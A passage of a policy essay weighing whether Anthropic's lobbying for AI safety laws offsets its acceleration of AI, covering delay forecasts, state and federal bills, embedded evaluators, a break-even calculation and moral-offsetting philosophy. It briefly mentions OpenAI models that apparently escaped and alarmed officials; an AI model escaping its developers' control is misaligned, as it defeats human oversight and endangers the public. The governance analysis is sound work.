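Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and has modelled the effect of each measure. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait continued throughout the period of rapid progress, they would be delayed by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week postponement of one training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

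These delays are much shorter than one might expect because work continues during a wait. Suppose a new model would double the speed of research. In a 90-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 45 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 45 days rather than 90. Postponing a training run delays progress even less, because researchers keep improving their methods and the run benefits from those improvements when it starts.

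Häggström made a simpler calculation that was more generous to Anthropic. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a point where the company could no longer stop it, and that development stopped completely during each wait. Six waits of 14 days then add up to 84 days, which he thought pitiful. On the same assumptions, the legal wait would add 12 to 18 months. Lifland's estimates are lower mostly because researchers keep working during the waits.

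Lifland's estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and he assumes that the legal wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. No such law will exist by then, but the estimates still give a rough idea of how much a slowdown law could offset. If Anthropic's existence had brought AI that can do most office work forward by four months, one law with a 60- to 90-day wait would roughly cancel that. No transparency law could do so, because publishing a safety plan doesn't delay anyone's development by months.

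Anthropic could claim only its share of the benefit, however. If its lobbying raised the law's chance of passing by ten percentage points, the expected delay would be a tenth of three and a half to five months, or 11 to 15 days. Lobbying alone would make up for four months only if it raised the odds much more or the wait were much longer. An agency with power to extend the wait would therefore be worth more than the initial delay alone.

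No such discount for probability applies to Anthropic's own restraint, because the company clearly caused it. But that restraint slows the field only to the extent that Anthropic leads it. If OpenAI is two weeks behind, a two-week delay at Anthropic changes which company reaches a new capability first but has little effect on the date it is reached.

### Pace or pause

Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks AI has great benefits, authoritarian states must not build it first, and it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

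Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. That would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two governments could then negotiate a slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence. The United States would then proceed as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China too.

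Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help greatly, and that an American lead of some months, extended by export controls, might provide part of that time. Lifland thinks the work needs many years of slowdown even with AI's help, far longer than any American lead. If Lifland is right, a deal with China is essential, and a domestic law like the one Amodei outlined could delay the danger but not remove it.

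Neither Amodei nor Lifland can show how long the research will take. If Amodei is too optimistic, his plan ends with dangerous systems that nobody knows how to control. Lifland's plan would delay the benefits of AI for longer than necessary if he is too pessimistic, and might needlessly give up some of the lead over China. Both plans also face the problem of whether China is willing to negotiate. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline is far short of an agreement to slow down.

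They also disagree about the best way to slow AI inside the United States. Lifland supports the principles on risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, but would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models whose safety lags behind their abilities. He argues that the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgements about which models are safe enough. Anthropic made much the same point about SB 1047 in 2024. An inspector can measure computing power more easily than safety, though a company with better methods would still make more progress under the same cap.

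Mowshowitz objected to the strategy behind the essay. He argued that by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top, Anthropic draws its rivals into both races. He considered this a bad tradeoff because he thinks the "top" is still woefully inadequate. He also pointed to Amodei's admission that the race to the top works from second place too, which suggests that Anthropic could slow down somewhat and keep much of its influence on other companies' conduct.

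### Whether a company should set the pace

In September, Karpf saw the main problem as who would decide. He found Amodei's suggestions appealing in the abstract, but thought they all benefited Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He accused Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself, and cited former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's point that the commission could already hold AI companies to account much more aggressively.

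Karpf's most specific criticism was of the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose huge fines, and that a company's invited guests have no such power. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that evaluators who earned a fifth of what the employees beside them earn would eventually apply to join them, while equal pay from the industry would make the evaluators dependent on it. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

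The accusation of self-regulation was unfair even in September, since Amodei had already called on governments in his essay to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. The November principles went further by adding licensed testers and a government power to block training. But a law alone would not remove the incentives that worry Karpf if companies could still choose and pay their evaluators, as they could under both Anthropic's leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act. A levy on developers, with a public body hiring the evaluators, would deal with most of those incentives.

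METR's work at Anthropic supplies evidence for both sides. Its estimate of the company's speed went beyond what Anthropic had admitted in public, which shows that an evaluator can embarrass the company that invited it. But Anthropic also decided how much of the evidence outsiders could see. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. That was true because the arrangement was voluntary, and it is the best reason to make the access compulsory.

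### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

In the first days of December, members of Congress put forward two proposals that could be measured against the principles. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues called them the strongest and most comprehensive proposals so far. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

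The MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

Anthropic does not appear to have taken a public position on either bill by early December, but both were only days old, so its silence means little yet. As written, the SAFE AI Act fits Amodei's principles well, since it includes the embedded evaluators and something like a speed limit. Anthropic could object to the liability clause. Amodei wants companies to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and a clause that made them pay regardless of fault would go beyond that.

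The MONITOR Act would be a harder test for Anthropic. A licensing system keeps a model off the market until an official approves it, while the system Amodei has described requires the government to justify blocking one. The difference matters most when an agency is slow, short of staff or unsure, because a company could then release its model under Amodei's system but not under licensing.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. That delay is a problem because, according to Hashim, Anthropic's Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. If Anthropic takes that forecast seriously, it should make a shorter timetable one of the first amendments it asks for.

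### Bullock's challenge and Amodei's reply

Critics in the AI safety community had already been collecting evidence against Anthropic. In late 2025 Mikhail Samin, a safety campaigner, published a long dossier on LessWrong, *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*. He argued that Anthropic's leaders had let supporters believe the company would not push the frontier forward, and that it had lobbied to weaken or stop safety laws. The leaked draft bill brought less hostile observers closer to this view. Hashim wrote in October that the bill made Anthropic's safety-first pitch "ring hollow" and that business interests seemed to have won. Mowshowitz's overall view was more mixed, since he thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes doesn't.

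Charlie Bullock of LawAI demanded that people judge Anthropic by its actions. This standard is close to the test for an offset, since under both, essays count only if they change something.

Amodei replied on 7 December in the long post that 凤凰网科技 translated. He thanked Bullock for his work but strongly disagreed with him. He wrote that Anthropic would support the five elements of the November essay and that this would soon be clear. He said Anthropic had been mostly on the defensive in 2025 and 2026, spending heavily to stop several attempts at preemption. He also said that in June Anthropic had proposed, without being pressed, that the government have the power to block models, and that it was the first large AI company to do so.

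Amodei's reply directly addresses three of the main charges. He argues that Anthropic sought the strongest bills that could become law when it lobbied on SB 1047 and SB 53, an account that the documents partly support. He concedes mistakes over the leaked draft but denies that it was an important effort, writing that if it had been, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington discussing it. He also makes a promise about what Anthropic will do next, which outsiders can check against its actions on AB 1 in California, the Massachusetts evaluations and the new federal bills.

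He also explained why Anthropic might oppose bills that safety advocates like. Some disagreements are about political tactics. Others, he thinks, come from the company's experience training and releasing models, which helps it see how a rule would work in practice and what perverse incentives it might create. He admits that Anthropic has some bias, but asks critics not to dismiss its arguments automatically. That is fair, because Anthropic had a good point in the 2024 dispute over fines about standards that nobody had yet written. But outsiders can weigh such arguments only when Anthropic makes them in public while lawmakers are still deciding.

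Amodei leaves several charges unanswered. He doesn't mention New York, where Clark criticised the RAISE Act in its stronger form. Nor does he discuss Anthropic's membership of TechNet while that group opposed SB 1047 and suggested a federal moratorium, or the allegation that Clark privately encouraged preemption in 2024. He doesn't explain the self-certified evaluators in the leaked draft, or respond to the report that Anthropic's objections held up a Senate bill. Because his post is about legislation, it doesn't cover the complaint that matters most to critics like Samin, which is that Anthropic pushes the frontier.

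His broadest claim is that Anthropic's advocacy everywhere matches its published frameworks and essays exactly. Some outside reporting supports this. Albergotti reported that Anthropic was privately lobbying Congress against the moratorium on state laws a week before Amodei opposed it in print.

But the claim is too strong even on Amodei's own evidence. He admits in the same post that the leaked draft on preemption was weaker than the public framework. He also says that Anthropic asked for more on SB 53 in private than in public. A more modest claim would fit what is known: Anthropic's private lobbying has usually pushed in the same direction as its public statements.

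He also blamed some of the government's hostility to Anthropic on the company's willingness to fight for regulation. That explanation fits the White House's complaints in 2025 but not the more damaging dispute with the Pentagon.

Anthropic could settle much of this argument by publishing its stronger draft of SB 53 and whatever it sent to legislators in Illinois. Its role in SB 1047 is the easiest to judge because its letters to Wicks and Newsom are public. Amodei seems to be leaning towards producing fewer such documents. In October, Mowshowitz quoted Anthropic's Anthony Cimino as saying that the company was still working out "if or how" to put the ideas on pacing into legal language. In December, Amodei was unsure whether it would draft legislation again, and suggested that an informal framework that members of Congress could borrow from might work better. Such a framework would make another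 embarrassing leak less likely, but it would make it harder to tell what Anthropic had asked for.

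## Whether the influence depended on building frontier models

Even if everything Amodei says about Anthropic's lobbying is true, the company's influence justifies building frontier models only to the extent that an institute testing other companies' models and advising legislators could not have had the same influence.

### Bargaining weight

An institute that didn't build frontier models would certainly have lacked the influence that comes from having to obey the law it recommends. That influence is crucial in Amodei's account of SB 1047 and SB 53, because he thinks a strong bill fails unless at least one large AI company supports it or stays neutral. The state bills so far are a rough test of his theory.

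| Bill | Developers in favour or neutral | Developers against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | xAI in favour, Microsoft officially neutral, Anthropic cautiously positive | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Newsom vetoed it |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 version | None known; Anthropic took no position but criticised it | Not clear | Hochul negotiated a weaker version |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it | None known | Law |
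| California SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic in favour, another large company neutral by Amodei's account | OpenAI | Law |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI in favour | None known | Law |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal, 2026 | Anthropic in favour | OpenAI, Google | In negotiation |

None of these five bills became law over the united opposition of the large developers, which fits the theory. SB 1047 failed with xAI in favour and Microsoft neutral, so a developer's support is not enough to pass a bill. But five bills is a small sample, and companies may stop opposing a bill once legislators have weakened it, as plausibly happened in New York.

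*Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both openly endorsed the Illinois audit bill before the legislature passed it in May. Anthropic may have improved the text or helped persuade OpenAI to support it. But if the bill needed a large company's endorsement, OpenAI could have provided it without Anthropic.

Amodei's theory also gives Anthropic a smaller role than he claims for it. In his post, which 凤凰网科技 translated, he says the company was too small to matter in 2024, and that in 2025 SB 53's drafters had to satisfy a large company other than Anthropic. So in both years a rival's neutrality mattered more than Anthropic's. Anthropic could still help by finding a text that a rival would accept, and a fellow developer is probably better at that than an advocacy group. It tried in 2024 and failed. In 2025, by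 Amodei's account, the bill's drafters won over the other company by compromising.

Massachusetts will be a better test, because Anthropic supports the independent reviews proposed there while OpenAI and Google oppose them. If the reviews become law, that will be the best evidence so far that Anthropic has enough influence to get a strong measure passed.

A company's bargaining weight probably doesn't grow much as it moves from near the frontier to the front. In July 2024 Anthropic had about 500 staff and no clear lead, yet California's legislature rewrote much of SB 1047 along the lines of its letter. By late 2026 Anthropic was arguably winning the race, but Congress had passed none of the safety laws it wanted. The comparison is loose because Congress is harder to persuade than California's legislature. Still, bargaining weight seems to require being a developer that the law would bind,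 and a company can be one without leading the race.

### What lawmakers learned

Some of Anthropic's knowledge reached the people who designed SB 53. In a press release about the report by Newsom's expert working group, Senator Scott Wiener's office said that frontier companies' own reporting, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, revealed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". Academics could not have produced those results without access to the models. But OpenAI was reporting similar results, so the experts would have had some of this evidence without Anthropic.

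The same press release described SB 53 as writing into law the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a law is easier to pass when companies already do what it requires, and Anthropic's responsible scaling policy was the first of its kind. An institute could have drafted a similar policy without being able to show that a company can follow one and still sell products.

Former employees can tell legislators what they saw inside a company, as Anthropic's founders could have done in 2021, but their knowledge goes out of date as new models appear. Outside evaluators can stay current only if a developer gives them access. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its speed depended on the company's openness with its data. A more secretive developer in Anthropic's place might have shown METR nothing, though a government can also compel that openness.

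Anthropic's largest effect on lawmakers' beliefs probably came from a model, Mythos, rather than from its advice. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. After months of dismissing national security risks from AI, the White House called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' hacking abilities before release. Officials even considered compulsory licensing like that for drugs. Trahan also cited Mythos as her reason for backing a federal bill.

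No institute could have done that. But it is odd to credit a company with alerting people to a danger it had just built. Another developer would have reached similar abilities before long, and OpenAI's escaped models alarmed officials in July without anyone intending it. Anthropic can fairly claim that it announced the danger early and restricted the model, when a competitor might have released it with less warning. That perhaps gave people some extra months of notice, but whatever Anthropic did to make such models arrive sooner counts against that benefit.

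Legislators have said little that would settle the question. Neither Wiener, who amended SB 1047 partly to meet Anthropic's concerns, nor Trahan has said that a bill would have failed without the company's lobbying.

### Money

Donors without an AI lab could have given as much political money as Anthropic has so far, since other donors had supplied about three-quarters of the money Public First Action had raised by the end of June. Some of those donors may have made their money from Anthropic shares, in which case the group depends on the company for more than the quarter or so it gave directly.

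Opponents of regulation can also draw on a network of companies, which a donation can't easily buy. Pluribus News reported that Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed SB 1047, said the venture capital industry had mobilised a network of AI companies against the bill. Anthropic has tens of thousands of start-ups among its customers and could try to build a similar network in favour of safety laws, but it has not visibly done so.

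Money may matter much more in the future. At Anthropic's value of $1.3 trillion, people who together owned 1 percent of its shares and gave away a tenth of their holding would donate $1.3 billion. That is about sixteen times what Public First Action had raised by June, and few donors elsewhere could match it. But giving on this scale has not happened yet, and investors who grow rich from AI may also spend their gains fighting regulation.

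### What groups without frontier models achieved

California's Senate passed SB 1047 two months before Anthropic sent its letter, when the bill still included a new regulator and fines that could be imposed before any harm occurred. The bill's backers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, neither of which trains frontier models. New York's legislature also passed the stronger version of the RAISE Act without Anthropic's support.

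Anthropic itself credited SB 53's "trust but verify" approach to Newsom's working group of academics and industry experts. Two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, are co-sponsoring AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53.

LawAI, where Bullock works, is a good example of technical influence without a lab. In July 2026 Bullock called the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode too many state laws. He suggested overriding only state rules on subjects the federal law covered. He also pointed out that the draft protected only whistleblowers who reported lawbreaking, and that it set no clear consequence if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix both defects. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, took a narrower approach to state laws.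 Other people were pressing the same points, so it is no easier to prove that LawAI made a difference than that Anthropic did.

Groups that don't build models have also changed Anthropic's own position. Within days of the leak, Stanciuc reported that criticism from Encode, LawAI and others had led Anthropic to promise changes to its federal draft.

These groups have had less success with governors. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after weakening it. A governor who worries about driving companies away wants to hear from a company, so Anthropic's endorsement had the best chance of adding something here. In September 2025, while SB 53 awaited Newsom's signature, TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* observed that Silicon Valley no longer seemed to be at war with Wiener. A year earlier, a house of AI programmers had thrown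 a party to celebrate the veto of SB 1047. But SB 53 was also much milder, as the headline of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* suggests, and that may explain the change better than Anthropic's support does.

### A break-even calculation

A simple inequality shows how much influence Anthropic would need. The numbers are purely illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them. Advocacy offsets acceleration only if

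q × r > a + w

where:

- **q** is the chance that Anthropic's presence at the frontier decides whether a law passes. If a bill has a 30 percent chance without the company and a 55 percent chance with it, q is 25 percent.
- **r** is the risk of catastrophe that the law removes, in percentage points.
- **a** is the risk that Anthropic adds by speeding up AI.
- **w** is the expected risk that it adds by weakening other laws.

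If a law cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 8 percent, r is 2 points. If Anthropic has brought dangerous AI forward by four months, and each lost month adds 0.1 points of risk, a is 0.4. If its leaked draft also raised by 5 percentage points the chance of a federal law that would remove 2 points' worth of state protection, w is 5 percent of 2, or 0.1. Anthropic then needs q × 2 to exceed 0.4 + 0.1, so q must be more than 25 percent.

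Halving or doubling one input at a time changes the required q as follows.

| Input | Starting value | Required q if halved | Required q if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk the law removes (r) | 2 points | 50% | 12.5% |
| Risk from acceleration (a) | 0.4 points | 15% | 45% |
| Risk from weakening other laws (w) | 0.1 points | 22.5% | 30% |

The strength of the law matters most. If it removes less than half a point of risk, Anthropic's advocacy can't offset the risk from its capability work on these assumptions, even if the law would certainly have failed without Anthropic. That is a serious problem for existing laws. Bullock notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones safety framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. He also expects Illinois's auditors, like those in Anthropic's draft, to compete to be lenient. If SB 53 removes a tenth of a point,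 Anthropic's advocacy for it would offset at most a fifth of the risk from its capability work.

A 25 percent effect on a strong law is also an optimistic assumption. The evidence on SB 53 supports a guess of perhaps 5 to 15 percent, and SB 53 was easier to pass than a law that lets the government block models. At 10 percent, Anthropic would need a law that removed 5 points of risk.

The same calculation can include the delay of three and a half to five months that Lifland expects from a legal waiting period. At 0.1 points a month, the delay alone would remove 0.35 to 0.5 points. Even if Anthropic deserved all the credit, that would at best just offset the 0.5. A law worth 2 points would therefore have to make models much safer as well as delay them.

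Weakening other laws matters least in the table, mostly because its starting value is small. If the leaked draft had raised the chance of a bad federal law by 20 percentage points instead of 5, w would be 0.4 and the required q would be 40 percent. Hashim reports that the draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make court orders harder to get than they are now. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, said that anyone who overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Anthropic's promise to change the draft lowers this risk, provided the change is included in whatever Congress eventually passes.

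A defender could fairly add up the effects of several laws. Five bills, each with a q of 5 percent and each removing 2 points of risk, would together reach the necessary 0.5. But state laws mostly bind the same few companies, so the fifth probably removes much less risk than the first.

How far ahead Anthropic is also matters in this calculation. At a q of 25 percent, the company breaks even. Suppose that dropping from first place to a close second halved its acceleration to 0.2 points and lowered q to 20 percent. The law's expected benefit would then be 0.4 points against a harm of 0.3, so the company would do more good by slowing down. It is a guess that q would fall only that far, but the evidence from 2024 gives it some support.

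This analysis leaves out the benefits of getting AI sooner, Anthropic's safety research, and the example it sets for rivals. These might justify the company even if its lobbying does not, but that would need separate evidence.

### Whether a good law can excuse the risk

Some philosophers would reject the trade even if Anthropic's advocacy did more good than its capability work did harm. They have studied such trades mainly through carbon offsets and meat-eating. Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* describes a man who eats meat but gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities to make up for it. Foerster counts this as an attempted offset partly because the man could have donated without eating meat. If you can reach five people in danger only by stepping on a bystander's foot, your rescue is not an offset in this sense, because the rescue depends on the harm.

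John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, make a similar distinction. If a traveller can afford an offset only because of what she earns on the trip, they doubt that she is offsetting at all. She is choosing the lesser evil. (Amanda Askell also co-wrote *Claude's Constitution*.)

Anthropic's defenders face a difficulty either way. If an institute could have won the same laws, Anthropic could have done the good without the harm, and most of the moral theories that John and colleagues examine imply that it should have. If only a frontier developer could have won them, the defence is that building Claude was the lesser evil. That defence is respectable, but it usually requires the harm prevented to be substantially greater than the harm done. Deigan (2021), in *Offsetting Harm*, gives the example of a surgeon who may amputate your leg without permission to save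 your life, but may not take your right leg to save your equally valuable left one. By that standard, a law that removed only slightly more risk than Anthropic added would not be enough.

Deigan does allow breaking even in one kind of case. A machine is about to give someone a painful shock whose strength increases with the weight on a scale. A bystander puts a one-pound weight on the scale and takes another off. The victim is no worse off, so Deigan thinks this is permissible. This reasoning applies only when both acts affect the same harm. Faster AI and safety laws could both change the chance of the same catastrophe, so the argument might cover Anthropic. It would not cover Anthropic if Claude caused the catastrophe, because Deigan thinks it wrong to stop someone else's shock and then give the victim an identical one yourself.

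Most safety laws also restrain other companies, and philosophers disagree about whether restraining others counts at all toward offsetting one's own risks. Barry and Cullity (2021) set out a test for when a second action can make up for the risk of a first. Berkey explains their view in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* with the example of a boater whose trip releases toxin into a river upstream of a town. He may make up for it by extracting the same amount of toxin, but not by paying his neighbour to cancel an equally dirty trip, because the neighbour had no right to pollute the river either. If that is right, making OpenAI safer does nothing to excuse the risks that Anthropic creates.

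Berkey thinks Barry and Cullity's view is too strict. Suppose the boater and Ned would each add 100 units of toxin. For $100, the boater can extract 100 units and leave Ned alone, so the river ends up 100 units dirtier. Or he can pay Ned $50 to stay at home and use the other $50 to extract 50 units, so the river ends up only 50 units dirtier. Barry and Cullity's view permits the first plan and forbids the second, although the second is better for the town. Berkey would allow the second, as long as the boater spends at least enough to remove all of his own pollution.

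For Anthropic, that would mean it could lobby instead of slowing down only if the lobbying cost it as much as cancelling its own acceleration would. Gifts of $40 million, about five hours' revenue, would hardly be enough. Berkey thinks the boater should stay at home if nobody could extract the toxin, whatever Ned plans to do. Someone who argues that rivals would have built the same models anyway is reasoning in much the same way as a boater who points to Ned, by treating other people's recklessness as permission. Anthropic can reasonably reply that the boater wants a day out, whereas it builds models partly to protect the public. Berkey accepts that protecting potential victims can justify acts that would otherwise be wrong. The strength of Anthropic's reply depends on whether its work does protect the public.

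The people at risk have not agreed to any of this. Deigan thinks consent is unnecessary when an agent's net contribution to a harm is zero, even if the victims object. People also accept some risks from others without being asked, such as the risk that another driver's brakes are faulty. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, finds that what society owes to blameless people severely harmed by risky but very useful activities depends on which version of contractualism one accepts. Contractualism is the view that acts must follow principles nobody could reasonably reject. Compensation makes sense after a car accident, but it is useless after a disaster that leaves nobody to compensate. A law that lets an elected government block a model would give the public something closer to consent. Anthropic first proposed that power in June 2026, after years of building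 frontier models.

Another objection is that an offset may help different people from those it harms. John and colleagues argue that carbon offsets do this because weather is chaotic. Emitting carbon in one place and removing it in another changes where storms strike, so some people die who would otherwise have lived. They compare this to an arsonist who burns down a family's house and pays for fire safety elsewhere. Barry and Cullity reply in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* that changing who might suffer is different from making anyone's prospects worse. Elson (2024) agrees in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* that offsets probably shift harm, but denies that this has to be unjust. The objection has less force against Anthropic if the danger is human extinction, because a law would then benefit the same people whom acceleration endangers, and more force if the danger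 is a regional disaster, such as a biological attack on one country.

In *Carbon Offsetting*, Baras (2022) denies that emitting and offsetting has the same net result as not emitting, and the difference looks larger in Anthropic's case. A catastrophe is permanent and time lost to acceleration cannot be recovered, but a legislature can repeal a state law, and the law might not survive a new governor or federal preemption. If a law has only an even chance of lasting until it is needed, an expected benefit of 2 points falls to 1, and the required q rises from 25 to 50 percent. The best reply is that laws can also spread. Bullock found that some of the federal draft's transparency rules copied SB 53 almost word for word, so a modest state law may do good even after it is replaced, though the copies may also spread its weaknesses.

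Finally, Anthropic is judging its own record. It decides which laws to claim credit for, and it redacted much of the evidence on how fast it is progressing. All organisations judge their own conduct to some extent, but few have so much money at stake in the result. Independent evaluators could estimate the acceleration, and legislators could say what difference the lobbying made.

Anthropic could also stop claiming that its policy advocacy offsets its contributions to AI capabilities. Foerster describes what he calls moral triage, in which people who expect to fall short of their duties start with whatever does the most good for the effort, without pretending that their other failings are permissible. A company could lobby for strict laws on that basis and still admit that speeding up AI is wrong. Amodei has called the acceleration a real tension but has not gone as far as calling it wrong.
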